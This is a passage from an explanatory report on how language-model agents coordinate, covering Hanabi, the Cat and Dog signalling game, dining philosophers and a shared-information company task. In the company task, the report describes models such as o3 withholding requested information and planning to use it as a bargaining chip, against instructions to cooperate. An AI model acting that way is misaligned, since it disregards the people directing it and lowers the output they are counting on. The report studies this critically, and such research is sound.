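### Why the extra information helped some models and hurt others

The Sherlock prompt raised the scores of nearly all the reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.9, but o4-mini gained only 0.6 and did not benefit in four- and five-player games. The prompt lowered the scores of every other model except Mistral Medium 3. Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost 4.1 points, Grok-3 lost 3.9 and the GPT-4.1 models lost 2.4 on average.

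Ramesh and colleagues looked at the games to find out why. The reasoning models could calculate probabilities, weigh several goals and still answer in the required format. The others could follow simple rules, such as always playing the safe move, but their reasoning became confused when they also had to calculate probabilities. Most of them then lost their lives earlier in the game. GPT-4.1 also rated every possible move before explaining its choice, and a bad rating could distort the reasoning that followed. Mistral Medium 3 seems to have gained because it had little knowledge of Hanabi to begin with.

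Sherlock changed several things at once, so the deductions alone may not explain the improvement. A smaller experiment separated some of these changes by having Grok-3-mini play the same five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 12.2 with Watson and 14.5 with an earlier research group's prompt, which included the deductions. Removing the deductions from that prompt raised the average to 15.4. Sherlock, which restored them and told the model to use them in calculating probabilities, averaged 16.1. With one deal and one model, differences of about a point could easily be chance, but the results suggest that a list of possibilities helps little unless the model uses it.

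Four of the best reasoning models also played with the Mycroft prompt, and all of them scored lower than with Sherlock. The drop was about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini, and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A separate copy of o4-mini compared the players' notes with the true state of knowledge and gave Grok-3-mini 0.46 out of 1 and o4-mini 0.25. The exact figures deserve some caution because o4-mini was also the judge, but Grok-3-mini's game score also fell less than o4-mini's. As with the long recipes in Collab-Overcooked, part of the difficulty is keeping track of what has already happened.

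Thinking about partners' intentions did not always help. Good players gain an advantage by reading more into a partner's move than its literal content, but a wrong reading can lose the game. In a further experiment, several copies of Grok-3-mini in different roles advised a final copy that chose the move. One adviser tried to infer what the other players meant by their earlier moves. In two-player games, its speculation made the results erratic, with one game reaching 23 points and a few others ending below 10, so the researchers removed it from the two-player version.

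### Larger teams and mixed teams

Scores tended to fall as teams grew, although DeepSeek R1 with Watson and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Sherlock were partial exceptions. In a larger team, each player must track what more people know, and useful information may have to come from two partners. For instance, a player may be able to identify their green 2 only after one partner points out their 2s and another points out their green cards.

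Ramesh and colleagues argue that the language models coped better with larger teams than specialised agents did. In earlier work, the specialised agents' scores fell from above 20 with two players to about 15 with five. But those agents played with unfamiliar partners, while the language models played with copies of themselves. R3D2's score fell far less when it played with copies of itself, so the language models' advantage in larger teams is uncertain.

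To test mixed teams, the researchers put one Grok-3-mini with one to four copies of o4-mini, using the Mycroft prompt. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points even when it took only a fifth of the turns.

Agashe and colleagues also tested how agents play with unfamiliar partners. An agent that had learned Hanabi through self-play averaged 23.7 with a copy of itself, but 11.3 and 8.0 with two unfamiliar trained agents. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.7 with a copy of itself, and 15.0 and 12.0 with the same two agents. Each average comes from only three games, but the contrast between the self-play agent and GPT-4-turbo is large.

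GPT-4-turbo may have had fewer private conventions because it relied more on the literal content of hints or on habits common in human writing about the game. That could explain both why it was steady with unfamiliar partners and why it scored low with its own copy. Newer models can still follow conflicting conventions, as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did in a simplified game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026).

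### How much the test itself matters

A model's Hanabi score can depend heavily on the set-up. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 6.0 for DeepSeek R1 in two-player games. Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 for the same model, also in two-player games, using a simple prompt. This 8.2-point difference is larger than the usual gap between reasoning models and other models.

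The SPIN-Bench figures for R1 are odd. Adding a third player apparently raised the model's score by ten points, to 16.0, but it scored 11.3 with four players and 13.0 with five. By contrast, o1 scored 16.4 with two players and between 14.2 and 14.8 with more. Ramesh and colleagues point out that the SPIN-Bench paper does not give the number of games or the deals, which makes it hard to know how much of the variation was luck.

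The prompt could account for some of the difference, since changing it moved Grok-3-mini's average by about four points on a single deal. The handling of faulty answers may also contribute. Yao and colleagues allowed ten retries after an illegal move and then counted the game as lost. Ramesh and colleagues found that DeepSeek models sometimes answered in the wrong format, and they recommend software that can prompt the model again or resume a game from its last valid move. A few games that ended early for this reason would lower an average sharply. Neither study tested this explanation.

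Researchers also disagree about what a team should score when it loses its third life. The published rules give it zero, but many studies, including that of Ramesh and colleagues, count the cards it had already played. In the data that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, counting the cards raised the average for pairs of people from 18.5 to 20.3. For people playing with older AI agents, who lost all their lives much more often, the average rose from 7.2 to 12.1. Counting the cards therefore favours reckless players. If people on BoardGameGeek recorded zero for such games, the comparison with them makes the language models look somewhat better than they are.

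### Interpreting a partner and predicting one

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, tried to find out whether it matters more to understand a partner's hints or to predict how a partner will understand your own. Each of fourteen models played in teams of five copies of itself. Whenever an agent gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and predicted how the receiver would interpret it. The receiver wrote down what it thought the hint meant. Another model then scored how well the receiver's interpretation matched the real reason, and how well the prediction matched the receiver's interpretation.

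In the example with Ann and Ben, the first score would measure whether Ben understood why Ann pointed out his red card. The second would measure whether Ann knew how he would interpret it. Almost every model was clearly better at interpretation than at prediction. Interpretation also correlated more strongly with game scores (0.76) than prediction did (0.58).

Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on helping models interpret their partners, but the evidence for that is thin. Both correlations are across only 14 models, too few to be confident that one is really larger than the other, and a generally more capable model would probably do better at everything. Interpreting partners well was also not enough to play well. Llama-3.3-70B scored 82 out of 100 for interpretation but only 7 out of 100 in the game, while Qwen3-30B scored 73 and 20.

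The best model, DeepSeek R1, averaged only 30 on this study's 100-point scale. If that scale is the usual score multiplied by four, 30 equals 7.5 out of 25, well below the 13.0 that the same model scored in five-player games in SPIN-Bench. Rankings within one study are therefore more informative than comparisons of scores across studies.

The strongest models of late 2026 appear to have no published scores for the full game. The averages of 15 to 18 come from 2025 models, and current ones may well do better. Ramesh and colleagues greatly improved a small model by fine-tuning it on Hanabi data, so low scores may partly reflect a lack of training on the game.

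### Skill and motive in a game with one score

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes Hanabi as a game that people can only play cooperatively. It is a pure coordination game with complete task interdependence, so no player gains by withholding a useful hint.

A low score is therefore evidence of limited skill and almost no evidence of unwillingness to cooperate. The models' mistakes fit this reading. In one game, a model played the green 5 when the green stack had only reached 2, explaining that this would add three points. It was trying to raise the team's score but had misunderstood the rules, which were in the prompt. Reasoning models' improvement with the Sherlock prompt also points to skill, because that prompt gave them more information and advice without changing their incentives.

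People's results depend on their partners in a similar way. In the games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, people took about the same literal risk with each of three AI partners. Their plays failed 14.4% of the time with a partner that chose hints by reasoning about intentions, but 34.4% of the time with one that did not. The difference persisted when the researchers compared the same people with both partners. The higher failure rate therefore probably reflects the partner's worse hints rather than people being less cooperative.

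As in the divided kitchen, high scores in Hanabi are little evidence of an agent's motives. To learn more, an experimenter could credit each player only with the cards that player puts on the stacks. Giving a hint would then use up a turn in which the player might have scored, and another player would benefit. If an agent understood the new scoring and still gave useful hints, that would be evidence that it helps others even when doing so could lower its own score. The ordinary game can't provide this evidence because all players share one score.

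## Choosing a signal without a prior agreement

Conventions like those in Hanabi help only if both partners know them. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working well with a partner at the first meeting, when the two agents were built by different developers and have had no chance to practise together or agree on signals. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid collisions by practising with copies of themselves. In each training run, the robots settle by chance on swerving left or right, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

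*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to explain how an agent should choose. Two strangers each choose a lever and earn 1 point if they choose the same one. If all the levers are alike, they can only guess, and they match one time in ten. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, it becomes the best choice, because it is the only one that both players can single out without a prior agreement. Guessing among the other nine earns about 0.11 points on average. Agents that practise with their own copies never settle on the 0.9 lever, because they can learn to choose the same 1-point lever.

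People who cannot talk to each other often coordinate by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to a famous landmark. Language models might be able to do the same because they read descriptions in words. But *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people and models can fail to coordinate this way if different options stand out to them.

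### The Cat and Dog game

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested language models in nine small games. They looked most closely at Cat and Dog, a game from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021).

Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob is on the other side of a wall. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and both are free. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points, or end the game, which earns 1. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal or decline to guess. A correct guess earns 10, a wrong guess loses 10, and declining earns 0.5. The two players share every gain and loss.

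"Light on" could mean cat or dog, and either meaning would work perfectly if both players used it. Let p be the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If he guesses, signalling earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 points for certain, so signalling is better only if 20p − 10 > 5, which requires p to be above 75%. If there is no reason to expect one meaning over the other, p is 50% and signalling is worth nothing on average, so Alice would do better to end the game for 1 point. Signalling is even less attractive if Bob might decline. If he declines a quarter of the time, p must be above 82.5%.

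### Conventions that seemed natural

The prompt told the models that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score in those games. Most models still used the light. Gemini 3 Pro always turned it on for a cat, so it did well with a copy of itself and badly with other models.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini recognised that neither meaning was inherently better and that removing the wall was safe, but it decided that 10 points were much better than 5 and that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. It did not estimate how likely Bob was to agree with that reading. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is a kind of warning, so the "natural" meaning of "on" was dog. It guessed dog without considering whether to decline, and the pair lost 10 points.

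Hayler and colleagues also gave each model the same situation 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so even a partner who knew this habit could not use the light to tell which animal it was. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the game best. As Alice they nearly always removed the wall, and as Bob they declined to guess when the light was their only evidence.

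The researchers then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. A copy may share the model's habits, which could be a good reason to signal, but only if the model has a consistent habit to share. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time and turned the light on for both animals. The two small models also got worse, removing the wall only about half the time when they saw a dog. The models acted as though their copies would know what the light meant, but most did not give it a consistent meaning.

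Changes in wording also affected the models' choices, although the payoffs stayed the same. When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red light and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often. When they translated the game into German, Qwen3-14B ended it early more often. Words can create focal points, so a model that was comparing the chance that both players would read the signal the same way with 75% might reasonably respond to some of these changes. But the models' choices did not shift in a consistent direction.

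### More reasoning and harder games

More reasoning helped some models much more than others. The table shows how often three newer models removed the wall at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much they reason before answering.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

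GPT-5.6 Sol is generally more capable than GPT-5.2 but chose the safe option far less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, took the safe option by removing the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice, played with four different partners, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had relied on its private convention. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, more reasoning lowered the average score from 3.2 to 0.9 because the model more often wrongly concluded that a shared convention existed.

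Hayler and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each play all nine games with a copy of itself, and report high failure rates in seven, ranging from 4% to 53%. In Cat and Dog, where failure means a score of zero or less, Grok failed 53% of the time and GPT-5.2 failed 9%. Even 4% is high because the games are very simple, each offers either a clear prize or a way to avoid disaster, and playing with a copy should be easier than playing with a stranger.

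One of the seven is a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, with levers replacing the animals and shapes replacing the light. After a round or two, the players can see what a signal meant and keep using it. Grok averaged 96 out of 100 points, so it could build a convention once it had evidence of how its partner behaved.

The researchers used a small version of Hanabi, with three colours, three ranks and a single life, to test whether the same mistakes occur in a richer game. In one game, the yellow 1 was already on its stack. GPT-5.2 held a useless second yellow 1, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1, and a newly drawn red 1 that it could play. Gemini 3 Pro hinted at both 1s to draw attention to the new one. GPT-5.2 instead applied a convention common among human players, that nobody hints at a useless card, and concluded that both cards were playable. It played the older one, so the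 team lost its only life and scored zero.

Each model's interpretation made sense if its partner shared the same convention. Hayler and colleagues attribute such failures partly to weak theory of mind and partly to models not noticing that no convention exists. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the two causes.

### A written statement of shared principles

In zero-shot coordination, developers cannot agree in advance on what the light means, but they can agree on general principles that apply to any game. Hayler and colleagues wrote such principles into what they call a coordination-friendly definition and put it in every agent's prompt. Under this definition, an agent should avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. To check for one, the agent considers whether a different signal would have worked equally well, or whether two players in the same position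 could swap roles. In Cat and Dog, using the light fails this check and removing the wall passes it.

The researchers tested the definition with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, in all 16 pairings of the models as Alice and Bob. Without it, the pairings' average scores ranged from −1 to 7, and the overall average was about 3.3. With it, every pairing scored exactly 5. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games raised the overall average to about 4.3 but did not make them reliable. Each pairing played only five games in each condition, so the individual averages are rough, but 80 safe games out of 80 with the definition are strong evidence that it worked here.

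In the nine games between copies, the definition reduced Grok's failure rate in six and GPT-5.2's in five. Some of these improvements came with large drops in score. In the ten-round game, both models stopped building conventions and took the safe option almost every time, so Grok's average score fell from 96 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 83 to 50. The definition also did not raise scores in the small version of Hanabi, where players need some conventions to do well.

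The definition caused a different problem in Brittle Bridge, a game in which two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. One agent has to go first, but either could, so the definition discourages both from doing so. Grok's average score improved because it had fewer disastrous collapses, but its failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because the agents waited for each other. The paper compares this standoff to a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through.

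An arbitrary convention can also be widely shared. The researchers had models write programs to play both roles in a game where the safe option scores 8, a successful convention scores 10 and a failed one can score 0. A convention that scores 0 when it fails is therefore worth using if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. Most of the programs matched the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2 in order, and pairs of programs from different models averaged 9.5. The definition lowered that average to 7.1, because it concerns whether another convention could have worked, while the score depends on how likely the partner is to use this one.

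The researchers later had a language model propose and test many alternative definitions. Under the winning definition, agents should prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations the partner might plausibly make. This is closer to the calculation in Cat and Dog, and it improved Grok 4.1 Fast's play more than the handwritten definition did. Like the handwritten definition, it did not help in the small version of Hanabi.

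### Philosophers who reach for the same fork

In Cat and Dog, two models fail because they read a signal differently, but agents can also fail because they reason too similarly. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) studies this with the dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science puzzle. Several philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent forks to eat and can pick up only one at a time. If everyone picks up the fork on their right, nobody can get a second one. The test counts this as a deadlock and ends the game, even though a philosopher could still put a fork down.

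When five philosophers moved one at a time and could see the latest position of the forks beside them, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never deadlocked. When all five moved at once, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of games, Llama in 77% and Gemini in 90%. Taking turns did not help Claude Opus 4.5, which deadlocked in 60% of games when moving in turn and 55% when moving at once. Grok 4.1 still deadlocked in 25% of games when moving in turn. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute these failures to a stronger tendency to wait.

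Deadlock was most common in three-player games, where GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of games without messages and 100% of games with messages. In one game, each philosopher decided to follow a "consistent" order by taking the right fork first, which guaranteed a deadlock. The rule would have been sensible if the order had given different philosophers different first choices. The researchers dropped the three-player games from a revised version of the paper because philosophers that moved at random also deadlocked about 60% of the time. With so few players, all of them are quite likely to reach the same way by chance.

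At tables of five, philosophers acting at random deadlocked in only 13% of games, but they ate less than GPT-5.2 did, so avoiding deadlock does not by itself show good coordination. In a follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), Mistral-Small 24B earned an average reward of 0.827 without eating a meal, because the scoring gave a bonus for avoiding deadlock.

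When the philosophers could send a message with each move, GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25% to 65%. Neighbours received each message only on the next turn, after the sender had acted, and GPT-5.2 did what it had announced only 29% of the time. The revised paper reports other changes tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of which worked very well.

| Change for five philosophers moving at once | Games ending in deadlock | Meals per time step |
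|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 0.15 |
| Goals removed from the prompt | 100% | 0.00 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
| One message sent with each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before moving | 0% | 0.56 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait sometimes | 0% | 0.28 |
| A rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |

Once the philosophers could exchange plans before acting, talking worked. Advising them to predict what their neighbours would do also worked, but this doesn't cleanly test theory of mind, because the advice also suggested waiting if everyone was likely to reach at once.

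The rule in the last row told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, and the one who misses it holds no fork, so the philosophers cannot all end up waiting for one another in a circle. The original prompt already asked them to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible as a group and share the meals fairly. Removing those goals raised the deadlock rate from 90% to 100%, but with 20 to 30 games in each condition, that difference could be chance. For this model, telling the philosophers to pursue a common goal made little difference when they had no way to choose compatible actions.

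## Sharing information when it costs nothing

In the kitchen games, Hanabi and Cat and Dog, the players share every gain and loss, so a poor score is little evidence that an agent is unwilling to help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) introduces a task in which the agents still need one another but each earns its own revenue. The task also removes most of what makes those games hard, since no agent has to guess what a partner knows or which convention it follows, and helping costs the agent nothing.

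### Ten agents in one company

Ten agents, all copies of the same model, work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with a different set. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four random pieces. Once it holds all four, it can submit the task, earn $10,000 and get a new one.

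The agents take turns in a random order each round. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces of information, send them and submit tasks any number of times. A public directory shows who holds what. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy.

Task interdependence is therefore very high at first. If each agent starts with ten pieces, the chance that an agent already has all four pieces a new task needs is about 1 in 19,000. On average, it must get 3.6 of the four from other agents. Interdependence falls during the game as copies of the pieces spread.

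An agent's own revenue, however, depends only on the tasks it submits. Sending a piece doesn't change it, so an agent that cared only about its own revenue would have no direct reason to send or to refuse. But the prompt tells every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others. Under these instructions, an agent should always send a piece when another asks for it. Yadav and colleagues call this difference between instructions and individual incentives the instruction–utility gap.

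The task therefore tests whether an agent is willing to help. The agent gains nothing by refusing, and the helpful action is obvious because the request specifies the missing information. An agent that understands the request and still withholds the information is disregarding its instructions.

High scores are harder to interpret. The agents are told to cooperate, so they may send pieces because they are following instructions, not because they tend to help others unprompted. Also, sending a piece neither helps nor hurts the sender only if each exchange is considered alone. Over 20 rounds, an agent might hold a piece back to get something in return, or send one to earn goodwill.

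For comparison, Yadav and colleagues wrote a program that requests every missing piece, answers every request truthfully and submits every task as soon as it can. A task takes two rounds, one to ask and one to submit, so the ten agents should finish about

10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles = 200 tasks.

The program averaged 204, because agents later in the game sometimes already held pieces that a new task needed. The study treats 204 as the ceiling, but it is the output of a group that answers requests promptly and volunteers nothing. If every agent instead sent all its information to everyone in the first round, each could submit two tasks in every later round, for a total of about 380.

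### Output and general capability

Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the ceiling and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. o3-mini reached 50%, but the more capable o3 reached only 17%. The table also gives results for two conditions in which software took over either the requests or the sending.

| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Sending automated |
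|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Output in the ordinary game had almost no correlation (0.16) with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction. The comparison between o3 and o3-mini is more informative because it shows that a more capable model can do much worse than a weaker one from the same developer, even with identical instructions.

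The main pattern held when the length of the game or the size of the group changed. In 30-round games, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 83% of the ceiling and o3 about 25%. With 20 agents, the ceiling roughly doubled and most models completed many more tasks. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, completing about as many tasks with 20 agents as with ten.

Capability mattered more in a different kind of test. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two agents half each of the information for a puzzle, then compared their score with that of a single agent that had all of it and could usually solve the puzzle. Across 11 models, the loss from splitting the information shrank steadily as capability rose, and the weakest models lost about half of their solo success.

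Each pair in that study gave one answer and received one score, so neither agent had separate revenue to protect. That may be why capability helped more there, although the tasks and group sizes also differed. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that the developer was the main predictor of how much 25 models cooperated, so willingness to cooperate may depend more on how developers train their models.

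Newer models can still fail to share information when they lose nothing by sharing it. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that should have settled the choice was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

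No agent in those groups was asked for a particular fact. Each had to recognise the importance of something only it knew and then persuade the others, which takes skill as well as willingness. Yadav and colleagues' task largely avoids this difficulty because the agents ask for each piece of information by name.

### Separating willingness from skill

A group can still produce little because its agents don't send what others ask for, or because they fail to ask for what they need and to submit what they have finished. To separate these two causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time.

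When Yadav and colleagues automated the requests, software asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, and the agents decided whether to send it. The researchers regard this condition as a measure of cooperation, because the requests are always made. When they automated the sending, software truthfully answered every request. No agent could refuse, so this condition measures competence at the remaining steps, asking and submitting.

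Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 86% when software made the requests but only 26% when software did the sending. It seems to have been willing to share but poor at asking for what it needed. o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern, with all three exceeding 90% when software did the sending and falling below 20% when software made the requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three understood the task but withheld information. The plain-language summary on the conference page for *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* goes further, stating that many of the models "refused" to help.

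However, when requests are automated, the agents still have two jobs: sending pieces and submitting their own finished tasks. Low output in that condition could come from a failure to submit as well as a failure to share.

### What the agents wrote

The prompt required each agent to explain its strategy on every turn in a field called "private_thoughts". Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage, or putting the agent's own tasks first. They excluded phrases such as "wait for" from their stricter count, since an agent might just be waiting for a reply.

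By this count, 39% of o3's thoughts contained such language, compared with 8% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything, and another called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". GPT-5-mini proposed direct swaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about answering requests first to build goodwill, which is cooperative but also suggests that the agent expected something from its colleagues later.

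Searching for phrases is a crude way to find motives. "Leverage" can simply mean "use", and a sentence that rejects withholding may contain the same words as one that recommends it. The thoughts are also explanations required by the prompt, and they may not match what determined the agent's choice. Still, the difference between 39% and zero is large, and o3's examples clearly describe bargaining.

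Yadav and colleagues find the bargaining surprising because, in their view, the environment has no market mechanics or financial framing. But the prompt somewhat encourages bargaining. It places the agents in a company and shows each of them a board of every agent's revenue in dollars, with its own entry marked. It also includes a warning that agents can alter the information they send, and that altered information halves the revenue of any task that uses it. Each agent rereads its earlier thoughts, so an early idea about trading can persist. These cues cannot explain why models differed, since all of them read the same kind of prompt, but o3 might bargain less without them.

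### Did o3-mini withhold information?

The results for o3-mini do not fit the withholding explanation well. In the ordinary game, it answered 95% of requests. Automating the requests should have helped such a cooperative group, but its output fell from 50% of the ceiling to 17%. Two other measures in the appendix help explain the fall: the share of requests that received a truthful answer, and the share of ready tasks (those for which an agent held all four pieces) that the agent submitted.

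| Model and condition | Tasks completed | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, ordinary game | 103 | 95% | 95% |
| o3-mini, requests automated | 35 | 77% | 61% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary game | 79 | 45% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini, requests automated | 38 | 65% | 71% |
| o3, ordinary game | 34 | 60% | 45% |
| o3, requests automated | 31 | 62% | 43% |

When requests were automated, o3-mini answered a smaller share of them, 77%. This may have reduced the number of tasks it completed, since one missing piece of information can hold up a whole task. But the software repeated its requests every round, and DeepSeek-R1 completed 94 tasks in the ordinary game while answering only 52% of requests. The lower response rate is therefore unlikely to explain why o3-mini completed only 35 tasks.

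The baseline figure of 95% is uncertain. A later comparison of game lengths in the same appendix gives o3-mini a response rate of 70.5% in 20-round games with the same average output. If that figure is comparable, o3-mini answered a slightly larger share of its requests after automation.

The larger problem was that o3-mini left about 40% of its ready tasks unsubmitted. It already had everything it needed for these tasks, so its colleagues' withholding cannot be the reason. The problem is even clearer with GPT-5-mini, which answered a larger share of requests when software made them, yet its output halved and it submitted fewer of its ready tasks.

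o3-mini also wrote little about withholding, with only 0.1% of its thoughts meeting the stricter definition. The runs that produced its thoughts averaged just 27 completed tasks, so o3-mini could perform very badly while rarely mentioning leverage or a plan to hold information back.

Another possible explanation is that the agents received so many automated requests that they were distracted from their own work. For o3-mini, the rough total of messages (the number of tasks multiplied by the average number of messages per task) rose from about 450 to about 815, which fits this explanation. Both o3-mini and GPT-5-mini also submitted almost every ready task when software handled the sending, so they were able to submit tasks when they had no requests to answer.

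But a flood of messages cannot be the whole explanation either. GPT-5-mini did much worse with automation even though it exchanged about as many messages as without it, roughly 820 or 830. Gemini 2.5 Flash's message total nearly doubled with automation, from about 310 to 580, while its output almost tripled. o3-mini and GPT-5-mini may have kept better track of their tasks when they had to write the requests themselves. Automating the submissions as well as the requests would test this, because the agents would then only have to decide whether to share.

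The evidence of unwillingness to share is stronger for o3, which wrote about bargaining and answered only about 60% of requests in both conditions. But o3 also submitted fewer than half of its ready tasks, so some of its low output must have had another cause.

### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes. The first explicitly told agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others asked for and submit tasks immediately. The second paid the sender a bonus of $1,000 per piece (10% of a task's value). The third hid the revenue board, the public system messages and the agents' own earlier thoughts. The table gives the average number of tasks completed.

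| Model | Ordinary game | Explicit instructions | Sender bonus | Information hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

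The bonus raised o3's output by 191%, to about half the ceiling. o3 was the only model that gained more from the bonus than from either of the other two changes. When explicitly instructed to send what others requested, o3 answered 57% of requests, slightly fewer than before. With the bonus, it answered 69%. This fits the view that o3 had been unwilling to share. However, the share of ready tasks it submitted rose much more, from 45% to 77%, even though the bonus paid nothing for submitting. Yadav and colleagues do not explain this larger increase.

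Explicit instructions nearly doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's score above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in the ordinary game. GPT-5-mini's improvement is hard to fit into the split between willingness and competence, because the paper first classes it as a model that withholds information, then treats its response to the instructions as evidence that it lacked competence. It may have had both problems, or it may have needed to be told that maximising system revenue meant answering every request.

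Hiding information had mixed effects. It more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, though only to 12% of the ceiling, and it helped o3-mini more than either of the other changes did. Yadav and colleagues suggest that hiding the other agents' revenue made weaker models less competitive. But the change also removed system messages and earlier thoughts, so the models may have improved because the prompt was shorter. Claude Sonnet 4 did 15% worse, but its results varied enough that this could be chance.

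The bonus also encouraged some sharing that nobody needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent 126 truthful answers for every 100 requests, up from 108, but completed hardly any more tasks. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that avoids this problem by rewarding a fact according to how much it helps teammates identify the right answer, so repeating something that everyone knows earns no such reward. If a fact raises two teammates' chances of choosing correctly from one quarter to one half, the reward is one bit for each teammate, or two bits in total.

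### A bonus is not a stake in the partner

An agent gets the bonus for sending a piece, whether or not the recipient finishes a task with it, so even an agent with no interest in its colleagues' success would have a reason to send. In the rule that helping is worthwhile when sB > C, the cost C and the helper's stake s were both already zero in the ordinary game. The bonus makes C negative and leaves s at zero.

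The improvement in o3 therefore shows that the model responds to incentives, but it doesn't test the effect of outcome interdependence. Even the response to incentives has more than one possible explanation, because a bonus also signals that sending matters and, if it counts towards the system's revenue, gives an agent following the original instruction another reason to send.

A small change to the experiment would test outcome interdependence. Instead of a fixed bonus, the sender could receive a share of the revenue from any task its piece helped to complete. If the expected payment stayed the same, a difference in information sharing would show that it matters whether the sender's income depends on its colleague's success.

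Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, came closer to such a test by varying an agent's share of a team reward. In this game, each of two agents must choose an option without knowing which is unsafe. Only its partner can find out, and to do so the partner must pay a fee and give up the chance to earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own. The partner can then post a warning.

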